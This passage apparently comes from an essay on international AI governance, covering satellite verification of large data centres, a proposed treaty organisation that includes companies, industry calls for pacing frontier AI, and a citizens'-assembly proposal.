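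How much trust governments need depends on what they want to check. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s is visible from space, and its electricity use is hard to disguise. If two countries exchanged lists of such sites, each could check the other's list against its own satellite images, without either admitting inspectors. An accurate list would be a reason to trust the next one. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive because it could expose company secrets, and neither government is likely to let foreigners into a military data centre soon. Governments could therefore start now with the locations of large sites and leave monitoring individual chips until the tools and the relationship have improved.

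### A seat for companies

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes a new treaty organisation whose members would include companies as well as states, research institutes and civil society groups. Bayer argues that large technology companies already control much of the infrastructure, agree on technical standards more easily than rival governments do, and will lobby in private if they have no public role. Governments would keep a veto over the basic ethical standards. The organisation would leave human rights out of its founding agreement and start with one goal that every country could accept, which is to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI.

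The organisation would enforce its rules by registering the interfaces through which other software uses powerful models. A company that broke the rules could lose its access. This would give the organisation more practical power than most UN agencies have. But it would leave a large gap, because people can download and run open models without a registered interface, and companies can do the same with their own models when they use them internally to automate research.

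Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it, but some leaders called for pacing in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. But competition limits what willing companies can do. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' conflicting incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Leicht and Singer warn that the risk could remain almost as high as before if a single major developer refuses to take part. Companies that coordinate on their own may also break antitrust law.

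*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity, rather than companies or governments, decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would have no commercial or military interest in racing ahead, but it could not control a data centre unless a government agreed to carry out its decisions.

Companies have to be involved because they understand their own systems better than outsiders do. The ozone treaty's technical panels offer a workable model, in which engineers advise and governments decide. For AI, company engineers could help design the tests and the methods of checking chips. Independent evaluators would need enough access to verify what the engineers tell them. Governments should set the limit, because a company cannot bind its rivals and would profit from a weak limit.
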